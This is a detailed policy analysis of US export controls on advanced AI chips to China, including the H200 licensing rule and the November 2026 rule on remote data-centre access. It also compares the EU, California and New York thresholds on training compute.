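In December 2025, President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security put this into effect with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The bandwidth figure includes every kind of working memory connected to the chip, so a maker cannot get below the limit by replacing HBM with another type.

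The table shows where several chips stand. The TPP figures are calculated from the makers' dense speeds.

| Chip | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Below both 2026 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H20 | 2,368 | 96 | 4.0 | yes |
| NVIDIA H100 | 15,800 | 80 | 3.35 | yes |
| NVIDIA H200 | 15,800 | 141 | 4.8 | yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 256 | 6.0 | yes |
| NVIDIA B300 | 54,000 | 288 | 8.0 | no |
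| NVIDIA Rubin | 140,000 | 288 | 19.2 | no |

The limits appear to have been set to fit the MI325X. A chip at the memory bandwidth limit could generate about 93 tokens per second for a single user of Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 69 on an H200 and 274 on a Rubin. There is no limit on memory size or on links between chips. The H200 has the full 900 GB per second of NVLink bandwidth, which the 2022 rule forced NVIDIA to cut on the H800, so the H200 is a better training chip than the H800.

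To get case-by-case review, the exporter must meet many conditions. It must show that sales to China will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from American customers. An independent laboratory in the US must test a sample from every shipment. The buyer must screen its customers, and the exporter must name any remote users from China and seven other countries. Military users may not have access to the chips, either directly or by renting.

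The volume cap, measured in TPP, is half of what the exporter has shipped of the same product to American customers since its launch. For a single product, this is the same as counting chips, and it means that China can get at most one third of the two countries' combined purchases. The cap for the H200 will hardly grow, because American buyers are moving on to newer chips. The rule also rules out the H20's approach of making a chip only for China, since a chip with no American sales would have a cap of zero.

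Another condition, which has received less attention, applies to buyers that rent out computing power. Unless BIS agrees, they must not pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone the licence application did not name. Read literally, this would stop a cloud company such as Alibaba from publishing an open-weight model trained on H200s, though BIS would struggle to find out which chips a published model was trained on.

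The better terms apply only to exports from the US, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the US first to qualify. They incur a 25 percent tariff there, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), which cites Reuters. The text of the BIS rule does not mention this tariff, though some news reports describe it as a condition of the rule or as a cut of NVIDIA's revenue.

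BIS defended the change in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, argued there that controlled sales of the H200 "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Thirteen months earlier, BIS had tightened controls on memory because advanced AI could help China's armed forces. These judgements seem hard to reconcile for a chip with 141 GB of high-bandwidth memory, unless China would otherwise have got equally good chips elsewhere.

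### The AI Diffusion Rule

For a few months in 2025, the US also planned to limit how many chips most of the rest of the world could buy. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued that January, divided countries into three groups. The US and 18 close allies would be able to buy freely, while China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo would be able to buy almost nothing. Everyone else, including India, Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, would be able to buy chips up to a cap.

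The basic cap for each country was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government that signed a security agreement with the US could double it. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year per buyer, about 1,700 H100s, did not count toward the cap. Companies that passed a security review could exceed the cap, up to about 320,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2027.

OpenAI alone used about 35 times the basic cap at the end of 2025. Because BIS set the caps in TPP, they would also have allowed fewer chips with each new generation. For example, 790 million TPP equals about 5,600 Rubin chips, or 78 of NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks.

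The caps never took effect. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS formally withdrew most of the rule in November 2026, in the same document that restricted rented access.

### What the US approved and what China received

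By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs to companies with Chinese ties, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). NVIDIA and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. Tencent could buy 150,000, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. If each chip ran as fast as Meta's H100s did, Alibaba's share could train Llama 3.1 405B in about two weeks.

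Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, publicly released these numbers in November. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) stresses that Alibaba and Tencent are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, but the Pentagon did not formally put Alibaba, Baidu and BYD back on it until June 2026, after the approvals, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

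Far fewer chips arrived. In July, Kessler told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In the quarter that ended on 25 October, NVIDIA sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. It stopped shipping them in November without giving a reason.

By then the Chinese government had become the main obstacle. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants its companies to use domestic chips, had not let them into the mainland. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused deliveries even before NVIDIA halted them.

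The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's accounts. If an H200 sells for $25,000 to $30,000, $2.4 billion buys 80,000 to 100,000 of them. That is consistent with a handful of companies having 10,000 chips each, but 600,000 chips would cost at least $15 billion. Either NVIDIA had not yet recorded most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

### Huawei's output and its memory limits

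China's leading alternative is Huawei's Ascend series. The Ascend 910C combines two processors in one package and reaches about 780 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, for a TPP of about 12,500. It has 128 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 3.2 TB/s, and on paper it is not far behind an H100.

Huawei has trouble making enough of them. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that the company would produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If all were 910Cs, they would equal about 160,000 H100s, less than a tenth of what OpenAI was using by December. Kessler had a reason to play down the output, since low production would be a sign that the controls worked. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies around 300,000 for 2025, which is still small by American standards.

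Chinese factories cannot buy ASML's EUV lithography machines, which limits how many processors they can make. The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) also limits production. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, would produce about two million HBM stacks in 2026. Each Huawei 910C needs eight, so that would be enough for about 250,000 chips. Huawei would need a stockpile of HBM to meet its reported plan, which is well above that number.

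Huawei has also developed its own memory. That same month, it announced the Ascend 950PR with a memory bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s, half the 910C's and a third of the H200's. At that speed, Llama 3.1 70B would generate at most 23 tokens per second for a single user. Huawei planned a faster version for late 2026.

Chinese accounts of the industry are more upbeat. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, the state newspaper Global Times quotes analysts who think chips from Huawei and its competitor Cambricon can already do much of the inference work companies wanted H200s for. Software for running DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Huawei's Ascend chips is publicly available. The article also mentions that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, raised its monthly capacity from 1.02 to 1.12 million wafers in a year. But that figure covers all kinds of chips, so it doesn't show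 how many AI chips SMIC can make.

### How large the gap is

The export controls coincide with a very large gap in computing power between US and Chinese companies. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, which is roughly as many as OpenAI alone used. The gap has probably widened since then, because the US share of new compute has kept rising.

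It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the controls, because American companies would have outspent Chinese ones anyway and Beijing has itself turned chips away. Licence applications give some indication of how many chips the controls hold back. NVIDIA and AMD asked to sell 3.4 million chips, which would have tripled China's stock. Alibaba alone sought about 950,000. Companies may well ask for more than they expect to get, but even a fraction of these requests suggests that demand far exceeded legal supply.

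Smuggling has reduced the effect of the export limits without cancelling it. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled, which is more than a third of China's total and several times what the legal H200 programme seems to have delivered to the mainland. Enforcement has caught a small part of this. One of the larger American cases, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025, involved H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, less than one percent of the estimated number smuggled.

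The US is also investigating Megaspeed, a large NVIDIA customer in Singapore, for possibly diverting chips to China. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on 1 December 2026 that some NVIDIA chips had ended up in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. He maintained that NVIDIA had obeyed the law and had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

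### Do the controls help Huawei?

Huang has long argued that the controls defeat their own purpose. If Chinese companies cannot buy from NVIDIA, they have to buy from Huawei, which gets a large home market to itself. Huawei can use the revenue to improve its chips, and programmers write software for them. In time it could export its chips and set the standards that other countries use. Supporters of selling to China add that NVIDIA's revenue there pays for research that keeps American companies ahead.

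This argument has some merit because NVIDIA's CUDA platform owes much of its value to its many users, and every Chinese company that moves to Ascend makes Huawei's software better. Ma Jihua, one of the analysts in Global Times, expects that a long halt in H200 shipments could speed up the shift.

But the events of 2026 count against the idea that sales would prevent it. The US allowed sales, but Beijing kept most of the chips out, so Huawei would have had a protected market either way. A defender of Huang's view could reply that Beijing adopted this policy only after years of American controls had shown how risky it was to depend on NVIDIA. That may be true, but lifting the controls now would not necessarily bring the old market back.

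A second reply is that more demand helps Huawei only if it can make more chips, and for now factories and memory limit its output. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms expert in the same Global Times article, named the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck and thought the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time". Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, so it has little reason to exaggerate the effect of American controls. This reply is weaker over ten years, because money from a protected market can pay for new factories and better tools.

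The revenue argument is weak at current sales. Business Today puts the $2.4 billion at about 2.2 percent of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue for the quarter. The argument would be stronger if China bought all 3.4 million chips on offer, which would bring in $85 billion at $25,000 each. But those sales would also give China more computing power than any single American developer had at the end of 2025.

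Members of Congress from both parties now want tighter rules. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report, describes several bills that lawmakers hope to attach to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say when an administration wants to loosen chip exports. The Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling and servicing advanced chipmaking machines for China. If production is holding Huawei back, the Match Act would probably do more to keep the gap open than another change to the TPP limit.

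## Limits on renting chips from afar

For most of the time since 2022, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an H100 could rent one in Malaysia. Its engineers logged in over the internet while the chip stayed in Malaysia, and BIS did not treat the service as an export. BIS changed its policy in November 2026.

### Why renting escaped the controls

US export rules apply to goods, software and technology that leave the country or change hands abroad. In January 2009, BIS advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud falls outside these rules, and it repeated the advice in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology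 to the user". BIS took a similar view of programs on American servers, which foreigners could run remotely as long as they could not download the software or obtain its code.

The advice was 13 years old when BIS began to control AI chips, and it left an obvious way around the controls. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top importers of advanced American AI chips. National Law Review (2026) attributes this largely to data centres that companies built there to sell computing power to China, but also cites suspected smuggling of some of the chips onward.

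Nobody has a good figure for how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute, which includes rented chips, is 1.1 million H100-equivalents higher than the total based on Epoch AI's figures, which excludes them. But ChinaTalk's estimate is so rough that the difference is very weak evidence of the true amount.

### Proposals before the rule

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 that the US require compute providers to run "know your customer" (KYC) checks, as banks do. Providers would verify the identities of their largest customers and report risky ones to the government. They saw an advantage in renting, because a regulator can limit a customer's compute or suspend access at any time. On this view, the US should supervise rented access and has little reason to ban it.

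*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Egan and others, 2024) proposed a larger role for cloud providers, who would also secure the models on their machines, keep records, verify what customers were doing and cut off those who broke the rules.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a narrower version. It would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finished the rule when the Biden administration left office a year later.

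Congress has considered changing the export control statute. In *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, Representative Lawler tried to attach the Remote Access Security Act to a larger House bill. The act would add "remote access" to the statute and define it as a foreign person's access to a controlled item through a network connection. According to WilmerHale, the act has some support from both parties but has not become law.

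### The 12 million threshold

BIS released its own rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", in mid-November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect when it was published on 19 November, while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027.

The main provision restricts shipping chips rather than renting them out. It requires a licence to ship advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to certain companies. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. The companies covered are those that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. China is by far the most important of these countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced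 AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, while National Law Review gives the number as 22.

The table expresses the threshold as numbers of chips. All the chip counts except Rubin's come from National Law Review. The Rubin count and the bandwidth totals are calculated from the chips' specifications.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million | Their total memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
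|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 2,500 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 3,600 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | 3,400 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 2,700 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 1,800 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 140,000 | 86 | 1,700 |

In NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, it takes five GB200 racks, four GB300 racks or two Vera Rubin racks to exceed the threshold.

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, since the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer order more than twice as much each year without a licence. But with 757 H100s, just under the limit, a company could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about five months, though Llama 3.1 405B would take about four years at the speed Meta achieved. Those chips would equal about 42 percent of the fleet that served all of DeepSeek's users in February 2025. The threshold therefore restricts large training runs much more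 than it restricts running a medium-sized chatbot.

Because the threshold is measured in TPP, a Chinese company renting just below it gets more than twice as much memory bandwidth from H200s as from Rubins, as the bandwidth column shows. A company that mainly wants to generate text would therefore do better to rent the older chips.

### Whose compute counts

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones. Data centres are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them so that they work as one, and a digital link is enough. Legal 500 concludes that an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting capacity across its sites.

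A customer that rents from several unrelated providers is a harder case. Decoupled DiLoCo can train one model in eight data centres over slow connections, so a customer could rent 757 H100s from each of eight providers and use more than 6,000 in total. Each provider would be below the threshold and might not know about the others. Whether the customer's software makes the sites "linked" depends on how strictly BIS applies its definition.

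Law firms also give different accounts of whose compute to add up. WilmerHale says BIS counts the access that covered companies receive at a data centre, which suggests adding all of them together. Katten tells operators to compare the threshold with the combined compute of each customer and its affiliates. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rented 500 H100s at the same site, their total would be more than six times the threshold, but no single company would reach it.

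Compute can also count when no Chinese company has an account. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the rule's preamble, which extends the control to customers from other countries that train AI models for a covered company, take part in such training or provide models to such a company. A German company that rents 1,000 H100s in Norway to train a model for a Chinese carmaker would therefore be a problem for the data centre and its chip suppliers.

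### What the seller has to find out

A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which in export law includes awareness of a high probability that the use will occur. The new rule also requires the supplier to get information from the data centre about its customer checks, including whether anyone in China or another listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

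NVIDIA and companies that build servers with its chips now have to examine their customers' customers. According to National Law Review, BIS wants the ownership checks because companies might otherwise avoid the rule through restructurings or spin-offs. Holland & Knight observes that the checks seem to broaden "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. A start-up with its headquarters and parent company in Singapore could therefore raise questions if an investor in Shanghai controls it.

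If a data centre starts renting above the threshold to a covered company after the chips are delivered, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in importing the chips. Suppliers who ship without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement in writing.

BIS reviews applications case by case, so it can approve them. It cleared 150,000 chips for sale to Tencent, about 200 times the number of H200s at which the rental threshold applies. Depending on how strictly BIS reviews applications, the new rule could end most large rentals or mainly help the agency learn who rents what. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) lists the criteria for this review among the questions the rule leaves open.

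### The 50 percent test

Since October 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world "for an entity" with headquarters in China. Most of the industry took this to mean chips that the Chinese company itself would receive. BIS now says the phrase has always covered more, including cases where such a company buys the chips through others or remotely uses more than 50 percent of a data centre's total compute.

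The 50 percent test has no minimum size. If a Chinese company rents 120 of the 200 H100s in a small data centre, it uses less than 2 million TPP, far below the new threshold, but the test still applies because the company is the main user. If the same company rents 10,000 H100s at a site with 100,000, its share is well under 50 percent, but it uses 13 times the new threshold. Together, the two provisions cover small data centres used mainly by Chinese customers and large ones where those customers are a minority.

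BIS applies the 50 percent test retroactively. Companies that built data centres for Chinese tenants in 2024, relying on BIS's published advice about cloud computing, may therefore have broken the law, and BIS tells them to submit a voluntary self-disclosure. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "significant but contestable". Katten recommends talking to a lawyer before disclosing anything, which is understandable, since it is hard to see how an operator could have guessed the 50 percent figure from that advice.

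### Existing contracts and recommender systems

Data centres that already provided "significant" compute to covered companies must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The rule does not specify what happens to an operator that applies in time but has no answer by that date. WilmerHale also points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift.

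The one exception is for compute that runs only "commercial recommender systems", which social media companies and online shops rely on to rank or suggest products, posts or videos. Systems that generate text, images or any other new content do not qualify, and a supplier using the exception must report the arrangement to BIS. The exception is uncertain because, as Katten notes, the preamble says operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence, which seems to contradict it.

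### Five more countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who will use them. BIS believes chips sent to these countries are more likely than normal to be diverted, and the Secretary of Commerce can add other countries to the list. Exports to about 40 countries already required such a licence.

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the US do not need this licence if the supplier files a monthly report. The report includes the parties and their parent companies, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the destination, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Microsoft can therefore expand a data centre in Malaysia with much less paperwork than a Malaysian competitor. The 12 million threshold has no exception for American operators, so it applies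 to both companies.

The United Arab Emirates gets easier terms. Most shipments there need a licence, but BIS presumes it will approve the application, and buyers on a special list don't need one.

### Data centres in the United States

A chip that goes from a factory to a data centre in Virginia for use there has not left the country. National Law Review concludes that the rule therefore does not cover compute rented from facilities in the US. A Chinese company could rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering the new licence requirement, but if the chips were in Johor, the data centre would need a licence.

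The new rule leaves out data centres in the US, which hold most of the world's AI compute, and by Epoch AI's estimates it applies to data centres with less than a fifth of the total. The omission makes some sense, because American courts and inspectors can reach data centres in the US directly, and a rule that pushes Chinese customers towards American clouds would put them where the US can watch them most closely. But the US can watch them only if someone collects the information, which the cloud proposal of 2024 would have required American providers to do.

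### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual wording for an agency announcing its own regulation. WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

It is unclear whether the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows BIS to regulate a service. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity is not an export. It had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing it needed a change in the law. A data centre operator that went to court would surely cite both.

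BIS can answer that it is still regulating chips. It has long restricted shipments based on how the buyer will use the goods, and in the preamble it calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes this quotation from a TechCrunch report. The answer is convincing for new shipments. If NVIDIA needs a licence to send a rack to a data centre in Jakarta, BIS is controlling an export, whatever its reason.

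This argument is much less convincing for chips that are already installed. When an operator in Jakarta signs a rental contract with a Chinese company, no chip moves or changes owner. BIS has to call the new contract a "transfer" of the hardware, but in 2009 it took the view that such a customer receives no hardware. The Remote Access Security Act would remove most of this difficulty by making the statute cover network access in its own right.

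### Counting shared hardware

The threshold is easy to apply when a customer rents whole machines for its own use, because the operator just multiplies the number of chips by their TPP. But TPP describes a whole chip, and providers also sell slices, hours and tokens. Katten advises operators to track the compute they allocate to each customer group, but doesn't explain how to do that for a shared chip. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up compute as key issues that companies should comment on.

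A GH200's GPU has about the same TPP as an H100. If BIS counts its smallest MIG partition as a seventh of that TPP, a customer exceeds the threshold with 5,306 partitions. Counting by the partition's share of streaming multiprocessors, which is 12 percent, raises this to about 6,250. If access to any part of a chip counts as access to all of it, 758 partitions are enough, although they do the work of only about 108 whole chips. Time-slicing is harder to count because each customer has the entire chip for part of the time. Counting the whole chip for every customer would give a total TPP greater than that of the installed hardware.

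TPP measures speed, so the threshold is most naturally read as a limit on how much hardware a customer can use at any one moment. A company that rents 5,000 H100s for a week would exceed it more than sixfold, while one that rents 750 all year would stay below it, even though the second company gets nearly eight times as many GPU-hours. A limit on speed makes sense if the worry is a large training run that finishes quickly, but speed is a poor measure of how much computing a customer does in total.

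Tokens are the hardest case. The preamble refers to "providing" models to covered companies, which suggests that selling access to a model can count, at least when the seller rents its hardware from someone else. But a given number of tokens doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of TPP. Each GPU in DeepSeek's fleet generated about 93 million tokens a day while also processing prompts, so 758 of them would generate about 70 billion a day. That number would be very different with another model, a different speed per user, or better software such as Alibaba's Aegaeon, which delivers the same tokens with far fewer GPUs.

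BIS could avoid much of this by counting only the capacity a provider reserves for a customer, and setting a separate limit for model access. Morrison Foerster already suggests that companies with several sites consider keeping the compute for covered customers separate from the rest. Separating it would make the calculation simple but would lose some of the efficiency of sharing.

### What a provider can see

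To bill a customer, a cloud company needs the account holder's name and payment details, and a record of which machines the customer rents, how many and for how long. It can also measure how much power the machines draw and how much data moves between them.

These measurements differ between training a model and serving it to users (inference). A large training run keeps thousands of GPUs working in sync for weeks. When a model serves users, the load varies with the time of day, and more of the traffic goes to and from the internet. Heim, Egan and their co-authors argue that this kind of information, most of which providers already have, is enough to tell training from inference and to estimate how much compute a job has used.

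Renting out chips does not show a provider what the customer's model is for. A customer with its own virtual machines chooses the software and can encrypt its files and network traffic. Providers usually promise not to look inside, and confidential computing can make doing so technically very difficult. By contrast, a company that sells tokens processes the prompts and answers itself, but it may know little about the customer if the requests come through a reseller.

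In one respect, the November rule fits what a provider can know fairly well, because its main test depends on two things a provider has on record: who the customer is and how much hardware it uses. The usage records are reliable when the customer rents whole machines. The identity records are only as reliable as the documents the customer supplies, and a shell company with a nominal owner may pass an ordinary check.

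Other parts of the rule depend on the purpose of the work, which a provider cannot easily confirm. For example, it is hard to verify that a cluster runs only a recommender system, or that a German customer is training a model for itself and not for a Chinese partner. Katten advises providers to have customers declare how they will use the compute, to prohibit resale to restricted companies, and to reserve the right to audit customers and end the contract. These terms give a provider some legal protection, but they will not stop a customer who lies.

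### Megaspeed and enforcement

Megaspeed, an NVIDIA customer in Singapore that the US is investigating, illustrates the difficulty. From outside, a company that buys many chips and rents them to Chinese customers looks much the same as one that buys chips and ships them to China. Before November 2026, renting them seemed to be legal and shipping them was a crime, so a suspicious regulator had to find out where the chips were. According to The Vanguard USA, which relies on TechCrunch, the government has reportedly wanted to put Megaspeed on a list of restricted companies. The public evidence is thin, and the case does not prove how other Asian cloud companies behave.

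Under the new rule, both businesses can require a licence, and the supplier has to ask for the customer checks before it ships. This makes it harder for a seller to claim ignorance. Malaysia's plan to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use, reported by The Vanguard USA, would also help. An eight-GPU server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 8,000 H100s would draw about 10 megawatts. A site that imported that many but draws only 2 megawatts either has most of them switched off or no longer has them.

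BIS has few inspectors abroad and no power to search a data centre in Jakarta. It can cut off the supply of new chips, and it has also threatened import restrictions and lower export status for countries that tolerate evasion. An operator that plans to buy NVIDIA's next generation of chips has good reason to cooperate. An operator that already has all the chips it wants, or buys them second-hand, has less reason to.

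## Legal thresholds on training compute

The EU, California and New York base their rules for the most advanced AI models on the total number of operations (FLOP) used to train them. These rules apply to a model's developer, whether it owns or rents its chips. Renting 5,000 H100s for a week exceeds the US limit on remote access, while renting 750 for a year does not, even though the longer rental allows more training compute. At 40 percent of peak 16-bit speed, about what Meta achieved, the week's rental allows 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the year's rental allows 9.4 × 10²⁴.

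### The EU's two thresholds

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the lower EU threshold at 10²³ FLOP of training compute. Developers usually have to document a model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data if the model exceeds this threshold and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

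The AI Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP. The law presumes that a model above it is among the most advanced and poses "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must also test the model, reduce any risks found, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross this threshold. That can be before training starts, because developers reserve the chips for a run of this size in advance. The developer may seek an exemption by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced, but the Commission does not accept safety measures as a reason. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as models above the threshold.

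Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A July 2026 law postponed other parts of the AI Act but not these rules, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

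### The American thresholds

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California kept the 10²⁶ threshold in its 2025 law, SB 53. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the law's main provisions. Developers above the threshold must publish safety information and report incidents, and they may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. Penalties go up to $1 million. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses 10²⁶.

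### How the EU tells developers to count

The Commission lets developers estimate training compute from the hardware or from the model. The hardware formula is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the average share of that speed the chips achieve. In one of the Commission's examples, a model took 370,000 hours on H100s. At half of the peak 16-bit speed, that is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

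U is the hardest of these to know. For Llama 3.1 405B, a U of 43 percent, which Meta measured in one setup, gives 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵. The difference is within the 30 percent error that the Commission accepts.

The other method is the formula 6ND, which the Commission recommends only for some large models that don't use a mixture-of-experts design. DeepSeek-V3 does use one, so its result depends on which parameters are counted. Counting all 671 billion gives 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the higher threshold, while counting only the 37 billion used for each token gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of that threshold.

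The Commission also seems to have made a mistake about long texts. A footnote allows the formula if the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the text, a test that any modern language model passes. Kaplan and colleagues, whom the Commission cites, instead compare the length of the list of numbers representing each token with a twelfth of the number of tokens. A developer who relied on the footnote when training on very long passages could report less than half of the true training compute.

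Every operation counts equally, whatever the number format. The US export measure, TPP, gives an 8-bit operation half the weight of a 16-bit one.

The lower threshold covers only operations that directly contribute to adjusting the parameters, while the higher one covers nearly all operations that make the model more capable before release. The table shows how the Commission treats particular kinds of work.

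| Work | Counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, and the developer's own fine-tuning | yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | yes |
| Earlier training of any weights the developer builds on or merges | yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | no |
| Training the larger model whose outputs teach a smaller one | no |
| Training reward models, which score answers | no |
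| Safety tests, evaluations and failed experiments | no |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | no |

The guidelines do not mention reinforcement learning by name. But answers that a model generates for its own training are private synthetic data, so the compute used to generate them should count. In the Llama example with twenty answers per prompt, the Commission's rule gives 46N operations for each token of answer length, nearly eight times the figure from applying 6ND to the answers that Meta kept. The guidelines leave open whether a developer should also count the compute used to score the answers with the reward model. SB 53 explicitly includes both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total.

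A company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure for a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, about what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are this large today.

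### From FLOP to chips

The next table shows the hardware needed to reach each threshold in 90 days, again at 40 percent of peak 16-bit speed. The rental costs are based on $2 per H100-hour, DeepSeek's figure for the H800.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it applies | H100s | Rubins | Rent for the H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | EU, general-purpose models; revoked US order, biological models | 33 | 8 | $140,000 |
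| 10²⁵ | EU, systemic risk | 3,250 | 800 | $14 million |
| 10²⁶ | California, New York, revoked US order | 32,500 | 8,000 | $140 million |

Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is above the EU's higher threshold but well below the American one. If OpenAI had used all the compute it had at the end of 2025 for a single training run at this efficiency, the run would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP in less than two days.

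A cluster of 32,500 H100s draws about 41 megawatts before cooling, but the 3,250 needed for the EU threshold draw about 4, and a cluster that small is easy to miss. A developer who trains for four times as long needs a quarter as many chips. The EU therefore relies on developers to report their own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the jurisdictions it examines has an independent technical way to check those figures.

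### A fixed number in a moving field

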